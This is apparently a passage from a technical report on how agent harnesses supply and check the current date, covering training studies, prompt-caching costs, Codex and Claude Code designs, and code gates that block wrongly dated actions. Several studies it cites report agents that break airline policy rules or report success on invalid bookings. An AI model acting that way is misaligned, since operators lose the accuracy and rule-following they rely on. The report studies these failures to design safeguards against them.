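A second training study gives more direct evidence about long breaks. In *TIME*, Das (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen3 models on conversations with timestamps, gaps and occasional turns that contained only a new time. The models learned to insert short passages of reasoning when the conversation called for them, such as after a long silence.

Das tested the models on 77 short scenarios in seven categories. The largest model's (32 billion parameters) overall score rose from 37.40 to 64.81 out of 100. Its score for recognizing that a gap had made earlier assumptions outdated rose from 3.64 to 58.18.

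Training on conversations with time gaps seems to have made the difference. The score for gaps was still 3.64 after the first stage of training, which mainly taught the new format. It rose to 59.09 after the second stage, which introduced those conversations. But the score for using time zones fell from 92.73 to 81.82.

These results call for some caution because Das built the benchmark alongside the training method, each category has only 11 scenarios, and another language model did the scoring. According to Su and colleagues, the benchmark also gives credit for awareness that appears only in the reasoning. A model could therefore score well by noting in its reasoning that a date had passed, even if it then gave the outdated advice that Su and colleagues counted as a failure.

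The main advantage of training is that it can cover decisions that have no fixed date, such as when to check a price again. But many harness developers use models that they can't retrain or can't afford to. None of these experiments used the appointment test, so there is no direct evidence that a particular kind of training removes the error found there. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash result shows that a model can avoid the error, but not how to train a model to do so.

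Comparing dates in software is simpler. It takes a line of code and works with any model, and in the appointment study it removed the error from all four models that had made it. But the event date has to be machine-readable. Su and colleagues had machine-readable dates because they wrote the cases themselves. A real agent's notes may contain dozens of dates, along with phrases such as "next Friday". If a model has to pick out the dates that matter, it can pick the wrong ones.

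Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested a system that divides the work between models and ordinary code, using the scenarios built by Chao and colleagues. One model drafts an answer, then another looks for facts about the user that have changed. Code confirms that the quoted evidence exists and that the new evidence is later than the old. If the draft depends on the old fact, a model rewrites it. The system's average score was 0.736, up from 0.686 for an earlier version.

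The code contributed almost nothing to that gain. In a test on 100 scenarios, the score was 0.733 with the code's checks and 0.740 without them, because the model rarely proposed changes that the code would reject. When Sun and He removed the step that identifies the changes, the score fell to 0.677. As in the appointment study, the difficult part was getting the answer to reflect what had changed, rather than putting dates in order.

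The method also costs more than a line about the date, at about $0.34 per three-question scenario, and it added about five seconds to a reply. When nothing about the user had changed, the full version still rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add questions for the user. A more restrained version rewrote only 3% and scored 0.723.

The computed relation is the better-supported remedy for appointments, deadlines and expiry dates that the harness already stores, and a developer can also build the comparison into a check on the agent's actions. Training makes more sense for judging how long information stays fresh. A developer who can't train the model could instead set an age limit for each tool, such as five minutes for stock prices, and have the software label older results as out of date. That would give the model a conclusion rather than a number of minutes, but neither TicToc nor the appointment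 study tested it.

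## Supplying and refreshing the date

Software needs today's date to compare it with an event's date, and the model needs it when the software doesn't make the comparison. In date injection, the harness automatically writes the date into the context, which it can do once in the system prompt, with every message, or in reminders while the agent works. A clock tool provides the date only when the model calls it.

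These methods differ in how quickly the date becomes stale and whether it survives compaction. They also differ in cost, because changing one line near the start of the context can make a request many times more expensive.

### Why a changing timestamp is expensive

The harness resends the whole context with every request, so most of each request repeats the previous one. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse its earlier work on the repeated part. The results a model computes for each token depend on the tokens before it. According to OpenAI, the cache stores these results rather than the text, and the provider can reuse them only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one.

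In a request to Claude, the tool definitions come first, then the system prompt, then the messages. According to Anthropic's caching guide for developers, changing even one byte, for example in a timestamp, invalidates the cache from that point on.

If one request's system prompt opens with "It is 10:02:43" and the next opens with "It is 10:02:51", the requests stop matching within the first few words, so the provider has to process the rest of the system prompt and the whole conversation again. If the harness puts the time in the newest message instead, everything before that message still matches.

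Cached text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and each use restarts the period, counted from the start of the request. Under the default, if a response takes four minutes, the next request has to begin within about a minute to use the cached text.

### A cost example

In November 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens for ordinary input, $10 for writing input to the five-minute cache, and $0.20 for reading it back. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context might make 100 requests, each within five minutes of the last. This example leaves out the model's output and the growth of the conversation.

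If the context stays the same, the first request writes it to the cache for $1.00 and the other 99 each read it for $0.02, for a total of $2.98. If the context starts with the time, and the time changes with every request, each request writes the whole context again for $1.00.

A reasonable size for a stamp at the end is 20 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates about four characters of English per token, so 20 tokens is enough for a label, weekday, date, time and time zone. Writing 100 stamps costs $0.02, and rereading the earlier ones in later requests costs another $0.02.

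| How the harness supplies the time | Input cost of 100 requests |
|---|---:|
| A line at the start that never changes | $2.98 |
| A 20-token stamp at the end of each request | $3.02 |
| A date line at the start that changes once, at midnight | $3.96 |
| A time line at the start that changes with every request | $100.00 |

A harness that insisted on the last method would do better to turn caching off, since 100 requests at the ordinary price cost $80.

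The relative cost of a badly placed timestamp depends on the model. Writing to the cache costs 50 times as much as reading from it on Fable 5.2, but only 12.5 times as much on the older Claude Fable 5. Cheaper cache reads have raised this relative cost, even though the price of writing has also fallen.

In this example, changing the date at midnight costs an extra 98 cents only because the agent is working at the time. If the user leaves at 18:00 and returns at 09:00, the cache has expired and the provider has to process the whole context anyway, so the harness can correct the date line at no extra cost. Caching is therefore a weak reason to leave yesterday's date in the system prompt, though it is a good reason to keep minutes and seconds out.

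A clock tool costs more per reading than a stamp. An agent normally has other tools already, so the clock adds little more than its own definition to the context. But after each call, the harness has to send the context to the model again with the result. With 100,000 cached tokens, resending it costs about $0.02, and writing the call adds a fraction of a cent. Two clock calls therefore cost about as much as all 100 stamps, unless the model calls the clock alongside other tools it needs anyway. Each separate call also delays the answer.

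### Choosing where to put the date

The next table compares the methods for a harness that uses prompt caching.

| Method | When the date becomes stale | After compaction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, written once | At the next midnight | The old date stays | Almost nothing |
| System prompt, rewritten daily | Only if the harness misses a change of day | The date stays | Reprocessing at midnight if the cache is still in use |
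| Stamp on each user message | During a long stretch of work without a new message | The old stamp may disappear, and a new one comes only with the next message | A few tokens per message |
| Periodic reminder | Between reminders | The harness has to send a new one | A few tokens per reminder |
| Clock tool | When the agent keeps working without another call | The tool stays, but the reading is usually lost | An extra model request per reading |

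Date stamps on messages work well when a person returns to an open conversation, because the first message of the morning includes the new date. They work less well for an agent running alone overnight, because compaction can remove the last stamp before anyone writes again. Periodic reminders cover that case, as does a clock tool if the model calls it.

Many products supply the date only at the start of a conversation, as Anthropic did in the Claude apps and Cursor did in its chats. A date line that never changes doesn't invalidate the cache, but the reply in *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* doesn't say whether Cursor did it for this reason.

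CNOE, an open-source project for platform engineers, put the date and time at the start of its agents' system instructions. The text includes the weekday, the date, and the UTC time to the second. CNOE's stated aim was to help agents answer faster by sparing them a tool call. If the harness rebuilds the instructions for every request, the seconds would change the text each time and prevent prompt caching, which could cost far more than the tool calls saved.

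Users can add stamps themselves. McFarlin uses a Claude Code hook, a small script that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The script adds a line such as "Friday, June 26, 2026 at 9:17 AM EDT (UTC-0400)" and tells the model to use that time as its reference for "now" and "today". This instruction matters because earlier stamps remain in the conversation, and the model has to use the latest one.

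Skelly's *Codex Quiet Clock* offers a similar add-on for Codex that supplies UTC and local time, the time zone, and the time since the user's previous prompt. A separate tool reads the stored session when the agent needs the exact order of earlier events.

### OpenClaw's time zone line and status tool

OpenClaw splits date and time information between three places. In January 2026, when the software was still called Clawdbot, OpenClaw's *Date & Time* (2026) described a system prompt that contained the user's local time. By June, OpenClaw had reduced this to a line such as "Time zone: America/Chicago" to help with prompt caching. A user's time zone rarely changes, so the line can stay at the start of the context for months.

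An OpenClaw agent gets the current time from the message stamps or by running session_status, the tool its system prompt specifies for finding the date, time or day of the week. The weekday and seconds were added to the stamps between January and June. OpenClaw also timestamps the events it adds to the conversation, such as a change of model, so an agent may get a fresh time even when no person has sent a message.

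### Claude Code's appended messages

Claude Code generally adds new information to the end of the conversation instead of editing the start. According to Anthropic, it does this with notices of changed files, newly loaded skills and changes of output style, which leaves the cached system prompt intact. A date update can work the same way. *Compare Versions* lists Anthropic's fix for sessions that had the wrong date after the computer slept, which shows that Claude Code is supposed to give the model a new date when a user reconnects.

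This design makes two do-it-yourself ways of supplying the date less reliable. The first is to add the date to the system prompt when resuming an old session. According to Anthropic, the resumed conversation keeps its original system prompt by default, and the new text takes effect only after a compaction or in a new conversation. The second is to have a script write the date into CLAUDE.md every midnight. Claude Code reads the project's main CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and keeps it in memory, so an open session won't get the new date until the user compacts, clears or restarts it.

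In version 2.1.75 of Claude Code, Anthropic also added last-modified timestamps to memory files to help the model tell fresh notes from stale ones. If a note says that a release goes out tomorrow, the timestamp gives the model a day to count from. The timestamp can also mislead, because editing another line in the same file makes the old note look new.

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic brought idle compaction to VS Code and its desktop app (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code summarizes an idle conversation of more than 200,000 tokens and uses the summary for the next message if the cache has expired. The first request of the morning then has no cached text except what other sessions have kept in the cache, so supplying the date again at that point adds little processing.

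### Codex's time reminders

In February 2026, Codex began including the local date, but not the time of day, in its description of the session. In June, OpenAI added periodic reminders of the time, a clock tool and an option to read the time from an outside source.

In *current time reminders impl for system clock (2/n)* (2026), rka-oai describes how Codex writes a UTC reminder into the conversation history just before a model request. According to Vaughan, the reminder looks like "Current time: 2026-06-23 14:32:07 UTC" and takes about ten tokens. Codex adds each reminder after the existing text, so the earlier text stays in the cache.

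Codex counts model requests, rather than minutes, to decide when a reminder is due. With an interval of 1, every request includes a reminder. Each round of tool use leads to another request, so reminders continue while the agent works without user input.

A larger interval saves tokens but can leave the agent with an outdated time after a break. Suppose the interval is 5, and Codex sends reminders before requests 1 and 6. The user stops on Monday evening after request 7 and returns on Tuesday morning. Monday's reminder is still the latest one for requests 8, 9 and 10, so if the agent answers the user's first question in one or two requests, it relies on Monday's time. The separate date line should still show that the day has changed, but the agent won't know the hour. An interval of 1 avoids this problem and uses about ten tokens per request.

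Codex forces a new time reminder after every compaction, whatever the interval, so the agent doesn't have to continue from a summary without knowing the time. Each session keeps its own count toward the interval, and Vaughan writes in *Time-Aware Agents* that each subagent does too.

The clock tool, clock.curr_time, lets the model check the time between reminders. Codex offers the tool only when reminders are on. If the clock can't supply a time, Codex stops the turn.

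#### An outside clock

By default, Codex reads the clock of the computer it runs on. *Add app-server current-time impl (3/n)* (rka-oai, 2026) lets another program supply the time instead, which is useful when Codex runs as a service inside a larger system. Codex sends that program a `currentTime/read` request with the conversation's identifier, and the program replies with the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The example in the code change is 1781717655, which is 17:34:15 UTC on 17 June 2026.

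The automated review of this change found that a subagent could ask for the time before the outside program had connected to its conversation, which would make the turn fail even though the clock was about to become available. rka-oai fixed this for the supported case of a single connected program.

The outside clock returns a count of seconds, which has no time zone, and Codex turns it into a reminder labeled UTC. So the clock can't supply local time in the way Vaughan suggests. A program could add or subtract hours to make the digits match local time, but the UTC label would then be wrong.

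#### Release status

Vaughan's two articles conflict on when users got the feature. The June article says it arrived in Codex 0.142.0, released on 22 June 2026. The later article says that on 29 August it was available only in test versions of 0.151, not in the stable 0.150 series.

The release records support the June date. OpenAI merged the code for the reminders and the outside clock on 18 June, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2* (2026) lists time tracking and reminders in a test version from that evening. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.145.0* (2026) records a stable release on 21 July, three version numbers later. The August article could be right only if OpenAI withheld the feature from later stable versions, which the article doesn't mention.

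Codex users have therefore most likely had the feature in stable versions since late June. According to the August article, it is off by default, so most users would have to turn it on in Codex's settings file. OpenAI's reference page for those settings didn't yet mention the feature on 23 June.

### Time zones and weekdays

An accurate clock can still give the wrong date if it uses a different time zone from the user's. Vaughan cites a report in Codex's public bug tracker (issue #26524) that the Codex desktop app supplied the UTC date to a user whose time zone was America/Los_Angeles. At 21:00 on 4 June in Los Angeles, it is already 04:00 on 5 June in UTC. If the user then says "deploy this tomorrow", meaning 5 June, an agent that counts from the UTC date schedules it for 6 June.

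This error appears only at certain hours, which makes it easy to miss in testing. Each day, the local and UTC dates differ for as many hours as local time differs from UTC. Los Angeles is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so the dates differ from 17:00 to midnight. Tokyo is nine hours ahead, so the UTC date is a day behind from midnight to 09:00. A developer in London would see the error for only one hour a night in summer and never in winter.

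Codex's reminders don't remove this risk, because they are always in UTC. On that evening in Los Angeles, a correct local date line would show 4 June while the reminder showed 5 June. Both are right, but the model has to detect the different time zones and convert one time to the other zone. Vaughan recommends naming the user's time zone in the agent's standing instructions, which helps but still leaves the conversion to the model.

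It is safer for the harness to do the conversion and show the zone beside the result, as McFarlin's hook does. A wrong setting can still bring the error back. For example, OpenClaw falls back to UTC if someone misspells the time zone in the setting for message stamps. Its tools for reading chat services also return times in UTC or in the service's own format, so an agent can see a message stamped in local time next to a search result in UTC.

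Some harnesses also state the weekday. In March 2026, glifocat proposed this for NanoClaw, an open-source personal agent, arguing that language models can't reliably work out the weekday from a timestamp such as 2026-03-05T08:15:00 (*fix*, 2026). The calculation requires a date whose weekday is known. For example, 1 January 2026 was a Thursday, and 5 March was 63 days, or exactly nine weeks, later, so it was also a Thursday. A model may guess the weekday instead of calculating it.

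A wrong guess about the day would affect the morning briefing in glifocat's household, because the agent has to know whether a child has a music class. A reviewer objected that NanoClaw's messages already had timestamps, though these were in UTC because of a bug. The reviewer then agreed that adding the weekday made sense, and glifocat reduced the proposal to a one-line change in how NanoClaw formats times. The project closed the proposal without merging it, after a separate change had supplied the time in the correct time zone.

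glifocat gives examples from daily use but no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It costs the harness almost nothing, though, since the weekday adds about one token and ordinary code never gets it wrong if the date and zone are right.

### Repeating the time in negotiations

Sending the time more often helps only if it changes what the agent does. In January 2026, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar tested this in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, using negotiations that had to finish within a few minutes.

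In each negotiation, two agents running on the same model played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They bargained over issues such as salary, vacation and start date. Each agent had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth, and some trades benefited both sides. At every turn, an agent wrote a message and made a formal offer. The other could accept it, make a counteroffer, or walk away and take a fixed alternative.

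The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this. In the control condition, they learned the total time only at the start. In the other condition, every incoming message also included the time left, for example "137 seconds left". The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of time limit and condition.

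Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) in the control condition and in 97 of 300 (32%) when they got updates on the remaining time. The value of their offers and the total length of their conversations hardly changed. But at the same deadline and payoff, the odds that an agent accepted an offer were 6.38 times as high with the updates.

The model could negotiate well enough when the limit was a number of turns instead of time. With a fixed limit of five to nine turns, the agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. They could count the turns in the conversation. Elapsed time wasn't written there, but they could have estimated it from the number of words. An average control negotiation had 627 words, which take 251 seconds at 150 words per minute.

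#### Other reminders

When each message said that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, the agents closed more deals than they did with the countdown. Part of the problem is therefore turning a number of seconds into a decision to settle. However, a fixed urgent message is right only when time is short, and an agent that gets it all day could accept poor offers for no reason.

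In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two other explanations for why the countdown helped. They repeated the total time limit at every turn, in case the agents had forgotten it. Separately, they told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each row has its own control group because results had shifted between the two periods.

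| Model | Added help | Limit stated once | With added help | Remaining time at every turn |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Total limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
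| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the limit never worked as well as stating the time left. The instruction to track time worked better than stating the time left for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but slightly hurt GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the charge for speech, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in only 21% of the 240-second negotiations with the instruction, compared with 98% without it. Harness developers can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

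The countdown's effects also varied by model. Five of ten model configurations showed a statistically significant improvement. Qwen3-8B without reasoning barely changed, going from 31.3% to 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never closed a deal in any condition, so its results provide little information about time. Some reasoning models spent so much of the time limit thinking that they had few turns left. In a second, harder scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest went from closing no deals to closing between 3% and 5% of them at the three longest time limits.

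All of these models are now old, and an agent that negotiates for four minutes is in a very different situation from one that returns after a weekend. Still, the study was a controlled comparison between stating a time limit once and keeping the agent informed of the time left, and keeping it informed worked better for most models that could negotiate at all. The software subtracted the elapsed time for the agent, much like the computed date relation that removed the errors in the appointment study. The study didn't test a bare clock reading such as "10:04:17", which might help less because the agent would have to do the subtraction itself.

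### Supplying elapsed time outside the text

All the methods so far put the time in the context as text. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds the number of elapsed seconds directly into a model's internal calculations. The user can't see or edit this number, and it doesn't appear in the conversation.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and left its original parameters unchanged. Their software turns the elapsed time, *τ*, into 31 numbers: 15 pairs of sine and cosine values on scales from two seconds to a week, plus log(1 + *τ*). Added components use these numbers to adjust the model's internal state, *h*, at 35 points:

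*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*)

The values *γ* and *β* depend on the elapsed time, so they rescale and shift the internal state differently after ten seconds than after a day. The gate *α* controls the size of this adjustment and starts at zero, so the model behaves as it did before until training changes *α*. The researchers trained these components and some other added parameters, which together make up about 0.3% of the total.

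The test gives the model a written situation and four possible actions, and the text alone isn't enough to determine the right one. For example, stored data may remain valid for an hour. The model should reuse the data if 30 minutes have passed and refresh it if two hours have passed. Other problems concern background jobs, deadlines, usage quotas and idle sessions, and some combine several rules with a fixed order of priority.

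| Model and source of the time | Correct actions |
|---|---:|
| Trained model, correct hidden time | 93.1% |
| Same model, no time | 55.1% |
| Same model, hidden time from another problem | 33.2% |
| Model trained with written timestamps | 98.9% |
| Untrained model with a written timestamp | 37.4% |
| Untrained model with no time | 37.3% |

The low score with the wrong hidden time shows that the model used the signal. When the wrong time called for a different action that was among the choices, the model picked that action in about 88% to 92% of cases. When the text stated a wrong time but the hidden time was correct, the model followed the hidden time in 90.7% of cases. Text from a user would therefore usually fail to override the clock. But a fault in the clock would directly affect the agent's decisions, and nobody could spot it by reading the conversation.

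Timestamps written as ordinary text did better after the same kind of training, at 98.9%. Without training, they made no difference to this small model. The comparison favors training a model to use written timestamps over building a new channel for them.

The hidden channel also generalized poorly to problems that involved only usage quotas. In training, quotas had always appeared in combination with other rules. The model chose correctly on 50.7% of the quota-only problems, and it often waited when the quota had already reset. A simple statistical model given the relevant facts as numbers scored 71.4%.

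Compaction couldn't delete a hidden time, because the harness would supply it separately with each request. But caching would probably still be a problem. If the elapsed time changes the model's internal results for the whole context, the provider can't reuse results stored for an earlier time. Siavoshian and colleagues didn't test caching or compaction. To supply a hidden time, a developer would also need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't normally give.

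For simple questions, such as whether stored data has expired or a quota has reset, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code over any of these models because it is more transparent and reliable.

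## Date verification gates

A model can act on the wrong date even when it has been given the right one. A date verification gate is code that runs after the model chooses an action and before the action takes effect, so it can block an action based on the wrong date, which a date line or a clock tool cannot do.

On Monday 5 January 2026, the agent in an automated stock-trading project wrote "Ready for tomorrow's trading session", although the US market was due to open at 9:30 that day. According to the incident report in Ganapolsky's *AI Trading* (2026), a script had supplied the date, but the agent ignored it. The project responded mostly by giving the model more text: a reminder to verify before every response, and a list of commands to run before making claims about dates or markets. A gate would instead have blocked the sentence until "tomorrow" matched the clock and the market's calendar.

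A gate also needs to check the date against a source outside the agent's context. *Lesson Learned* (2025) records an earlier mistake in the same project, in which the agent announced the next trade for 13 December 2025, a Saturday. The agent had copied that date from a script in its harness, so comparing the announcement with its context would have found no error.

### The procedure

Suppose an agent schedules visits for a repair company in Chicago. On Monday 16 November 2026, the office manager plans a visit for the next day, and the agent notes "visit planned for 17 November". The customer doesn't confirm in time. On Wednesday 18 November at 09:00, the manager returns to the same session and types, "She's confirmed. Book it for tomorrow at 10 and email her." The correct date is Thursday 19 November.

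A full gate would work through these steps:

1. Read a trusted clock and convert the time to the user's time zone.
2. Find the dates, weekdays and relative words, such as "tomorrow", in the proposed action and the request behind it.
3. Resolve each relative word to a calendar date, counting from the moment its author wrote it.
4. Compute the weekday of each date and whether it is past, present or future.
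5. Compare the results with the dates the agent used and with the rules for that kind of action. For example, a visit can't start in the past.
6. Pass the action, correct it, or block it with a message that explains the mismatch.
7. Log the clock reading, the original words, the resolved date and the outcome.

In step 3, if compaction has removed the time of the message and the harness hasn't stored it elsewhere, the gate should ask the user which day the word meant.

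In step 6, the gate should correct an action by itself only when there is one possible correction. If an agent writes "Friday 19 November" and the 19th is a Thursday, either the weekday or the date could be wrong. The gate can find out which only by checking another source, such as the booking.

### At session start or after compaction

The earliest useful check compares the date in the agent's context with the clock. In *Date Validation* (2025), Reis describes a version written as a skill for a coding agent. The agent must compare the date the harness supplied with the output of the `date` command. If the two differ, the agent must stop all edits and have the user restart the session. Reis names context compression as the likely cause of a mismatch.

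Comparing the dates can reveal a stale one, but it can't reveal an error if both came from the same wrong clock. A restart is a drastic remedy when the harness could replace the line containing the old date. The procedure consists of written instructions, so it works only if the model follows them. One of its examples gives 12 November 2025 as a Tuesday, although it was a Wednesday, and the correct weekday appears elsewhere in the same file. An agent that copied this example would replace a correct weekday with a wrong one.

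Claude Code can run this check in software, using hooks like the script that stamps McFarlin's messages. Anthropic describes a hook that adds text to the context after every compaction, and that text could be the output of the date command. Another hook runs before compaction, and its output becomes instructions for the summary. A developer could use it to request calendar dates instead of words like "tomorrow".

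A hook that runs at session start can't block anything. According to Anthropic, if the hook signals an error, the user sees a notice and the session continues. A hook that runs on the user's next message can reject that message, so a developer who wants to stop work until the date is right has to put the check in that second hook.

In the repair company's case, the harness compacts the conversation on Wednesday morning. The check finds "Monday 16 November" in the context and replaces it with "Wednesday 18 November 2026, 09:00, America/Chicago". But the summary still contains "visit planned for 17 November", and a model can follow an old plan even when the correct date is in its context.

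### Before a tool call

The agent now calls the booking tool with 17 November at 10:00. The gate finds that this time has passed and that "tomorrow" in a message sent on 18 November means 19 November. It blocks the call and returns both facts to the agent, which tries again with 19 November.

Some dates are wrong regardless of the current date. In *Harness Engineering*, rickhigh gives the example of a user who types "March 32nd". The model passes the date to the booking tool in a valid format, the tool runs, and the agent reports success, even though any standard date library would reject the value.

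Keeping the model from calculating the date at all is safer still. In the forum thread *Agent Hallucination Data and Time*, a developer describes an AI receptionist that kept getting appointment dates wrong. The developer had put the date and time in the system prompt, then added a clock tool that ran before every scheduling call, but neither was good enough. A commenter suggests changing the booking tool so that the model passes on the caller's own words, such as "next Tuesday at 3". Ordinary code then works out the date, using the clinic's time zone and choosing a future Tuesday over a past one.

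The reply gives no results. Its sample code counts from the moment the tool runs, which suits a live phone call but not a message that the agent handles a day later. It also relies on a guess about what the caller meant by "next Tuesday", and whether "3" is in the morning or the afternoon, so the tool should read the resolved date back to the caller before it books.

A gate can also require a fresh clock reading before the agent acts. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes rules that Amazon's agent platform enforces outside the model. One type permits an action only if another call finished successfully within the last five minutes. AWS's example involves bank accounts, but a developer could require a call to the clock tool before a booking in the same way. This would guarantee that the agent had read the clock, but not that it had used the result. In the appointment study, models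 often read the clock and still gave outdated advice.

Another AWS rule, which permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, comes closer to checking the result. A similar rule for dates could permit a booking only on a date that a date-resolving tool had returned for that request. If the tool had returned 19 November, the agent could not book 17 November, whatever its notes contained.

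### Before a reply or file is released

The booking is now correct, and the agent drafts the email: "Your technician will arrive on Friday, November 19." The gate computes that November 19 is a Thursday and finds the same date in the booking. It returns the draft to the agent, which changes the weekday to Thursday.

Two people have published scripts to catch wrong weekdays after sending or nearly sending one in an email. *Claude Wrote the Wrong Weekday on All 5 Dates*, by DavidAI311, describes an email that offered times for a job interview and got all five weekdays wrong. The recruiter replied that 2 June was a Tuesday, not a Monday. Quietly Working Foundation's *When Your AI Agent Hallucinates Calendar Facts* reports a follow-up email in which the agent gave the correct date for a meeting but the wrong weekday. A clock wouldn't have helped in the second case, because the meeting was in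 the past and the agent already had its date.

Both scripts are Claude Code hooks that search text for a weekday near a date, compute the date's actual weekday, and return an error if the two differ. They use different search rules, so they make different mistakes.

The foundation's script compares every weekday with every full date within 200 characters. It would therefore reject the correct text "Monday, October 5, 2026 or Tuesday, October 6, 2026", because it would also compare "Monday" with October 6. DavidAI311's script avoids this by checking only a weekday in parentheses directly after the date, as in "June 2 (Mon)". But it assumes the current year, so in December 2026 it would reject "January 5 (Tue)", which is correct for 2027, and report that the day is a Monday. Neither script would catch the repair company's "Friday, November 19", because it has no year and no parentheses.

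Both hooks also leave some output unchecked. DavidAI311's hook checks only the tools that write and edit files, so it misses drafts that appear in the chat. The foundation's hook checks shell commands as well, but it lets through everything from other tools, including any separate tool for sending email.

The foundation reports that its script passed all 16 tests and produced no false alarms in production. The script also blocked the foundation's test commands and several drafts of the article about it, because they contained deliberate errors. The foundation then exempted its test folders.

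A hook must also return the right exit code to block a tool call. According to Anthropic, exit code 2 blocks the call, while exit code 1 normally lets it proceed. DavidAI311's script uses 2, but the foundation's published script uses 1. Under Anthropic's current rules, the published script would flag a wrong weekday but still let the agent write it, unless the developer had set failures to block. The foundation describes actual blocks, so it may run a different script from the one it published, or the rules may have changed.

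Ordinary chat replies are harder to hold back than files and emails, because the agent sends them without a tool call. Claude Code can run a check when the agent tries to end its turn, and send the agent back to work if the check fails. By then, the user may already have read the reply, because the text appears as the model writes it. To check a reply before the user sees it, a developer has to make the harness hold the text until the check finishes.

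At the end of a turn, 84EM has a second model look for unverified claims of any kind. The agent must then verify each claim it finds or mark it as unverified. Within a day, the check had flagged a claim about a software version. A second model can judge claims that no search pattern would find, but it can also make mistakes, so code is better for checking weekdays.

SKKU's *Autonomous deadline audit* describes a more demanding gate on a live website that lists conference deadlines. The model proposes a date with a link and an exact quotation, but it can't edit the site's data. A program then fetches the official page again and checks that it contains the date and the quotation, and that the date belongs to the right event. This last check matters because a page may list the submission deadline next to the date when authors hear the result.

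The site limits later dates more strictly than earlier ones, because a deadline shown too late can make researchers miss the submission, while one shown too early only makes them rush. In a single run, the program can move a deadline up to 120 days earlier but only 30 days later. For a larger change, it must confirm the same date again at least six days afterward. Until then, the old date stays on the site.

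### Age limits for stored notes

The appointment in the repair company's summary had a date that software could compare with the clock. Many notes, such as a product's price, have no such date but still become outdated. A gate can withhold these notes from the model based on their age.

Spinov, in *Your AI Agent's Memory Has No Expiry Date*, sets a time limit for each kind of fact: 3 days for prices, 7 for availability, 30 for schedules and 3,650 for reference facts. The program gives each note a freshness score:

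freshness = 1 − age / time limit

Negative scores count as 0. A note passes if it scores at least 0.5, moves down the ranking if it scores between 0 and 0.5, and is blocked if it scores 0. A price passes after one day (0.67), moves down the ranking after two (0.33), and is blocked after three (0).

In Spinov's example, an agent looks up the price of a subscription. A 40-day-old note gives $29, and a one-day-old note gives $39. The search program rates the old note's relevance at 0.903 and the new one's at 0.901, so without the gate it picks the old price. The gate blocks the old note and supplies $39. When the user asks about an old promotion and every relevant note is out of date, the program declines to answer.

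This demonstration uses five notes and relevance scores typed in by hand. Spinov chose the time limits after watching how often data changed on the websites his software collects from, and he describes them as settings to adjust. The method also needs a reliable date for each note. If the agent copies an old price into a new summary and the harness gives the price the summary's date, the price looks fresh again.

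### Written instructions and enforced checks

After an agent booked an appointment on the wrong day, Swanson (*Syncro*, 2026) added a rule to the agent's memory requiring it to verify the weekday with Python and show the day's name in the preview. If the model skips the calculation, a person may still notice a mistake in the preview.

Even when the model follows the rule, it can make a mistake in the next step. *Working with AI* (2026) describes an agent that was told to run the date command and then check the week's calendar. The agent correctly identified Monday 12 January but wrongly reported no meetings that day. The author's solution was to move such steps into code.

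Nobody seems to have published a controlled test comparing an agent's performance on the same dated tasks with and without a date gate. The nearest evidence comes from tests of gates that enforce other rules.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent on simulated airline customer service, using an open model with 26 billion parameters. With the airline's policy only in the prompt, 234 of 353 calls that changed data (66.3%) broke a rule. With a gate that checked each call in code, 3 of 116 (2.6%) did. The 66.3% figure falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the rule about asking for confirmation. In a retail version, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The checks took microseconds and needed no further model calls.

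Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether gates also help an agent finish its task. They used the same airline simulation, whose tools carry out forbidden cancellations without returning an error. Four gates raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once.

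Most of the gain with GPT-4o mini came from the gate on cancellations. Its rules cover the fare, the insurance, the timing and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The timing rule is the closest thing to a date check in this experiment, but Reddy and colleagues didn't measure its effect separately. Gates added little in a retail simulation whose tools already blocked forbidden actions. By the same logic, a date gate would add little to a booking system that already rejects past dates.

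#### The Context Gates experiment

artluai's *Context Gates* tests a gate that puts a required file into the model's context. The model had to write a story in 18 scenes using only five approved characters, whose names were in one file. In the first condition, the model had to open that file itself. In the second, the software pasted it into the prompt. The third added a one-time code, or receipt, which the model had to return with its answer as proof that the software had supplied the file.

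The table shows the average share of scenes that broke the rule, with 20 trials per condition.

| File access in the first condition | Model | Model must open the file | File pasted in | File and receipt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any of 18 files | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
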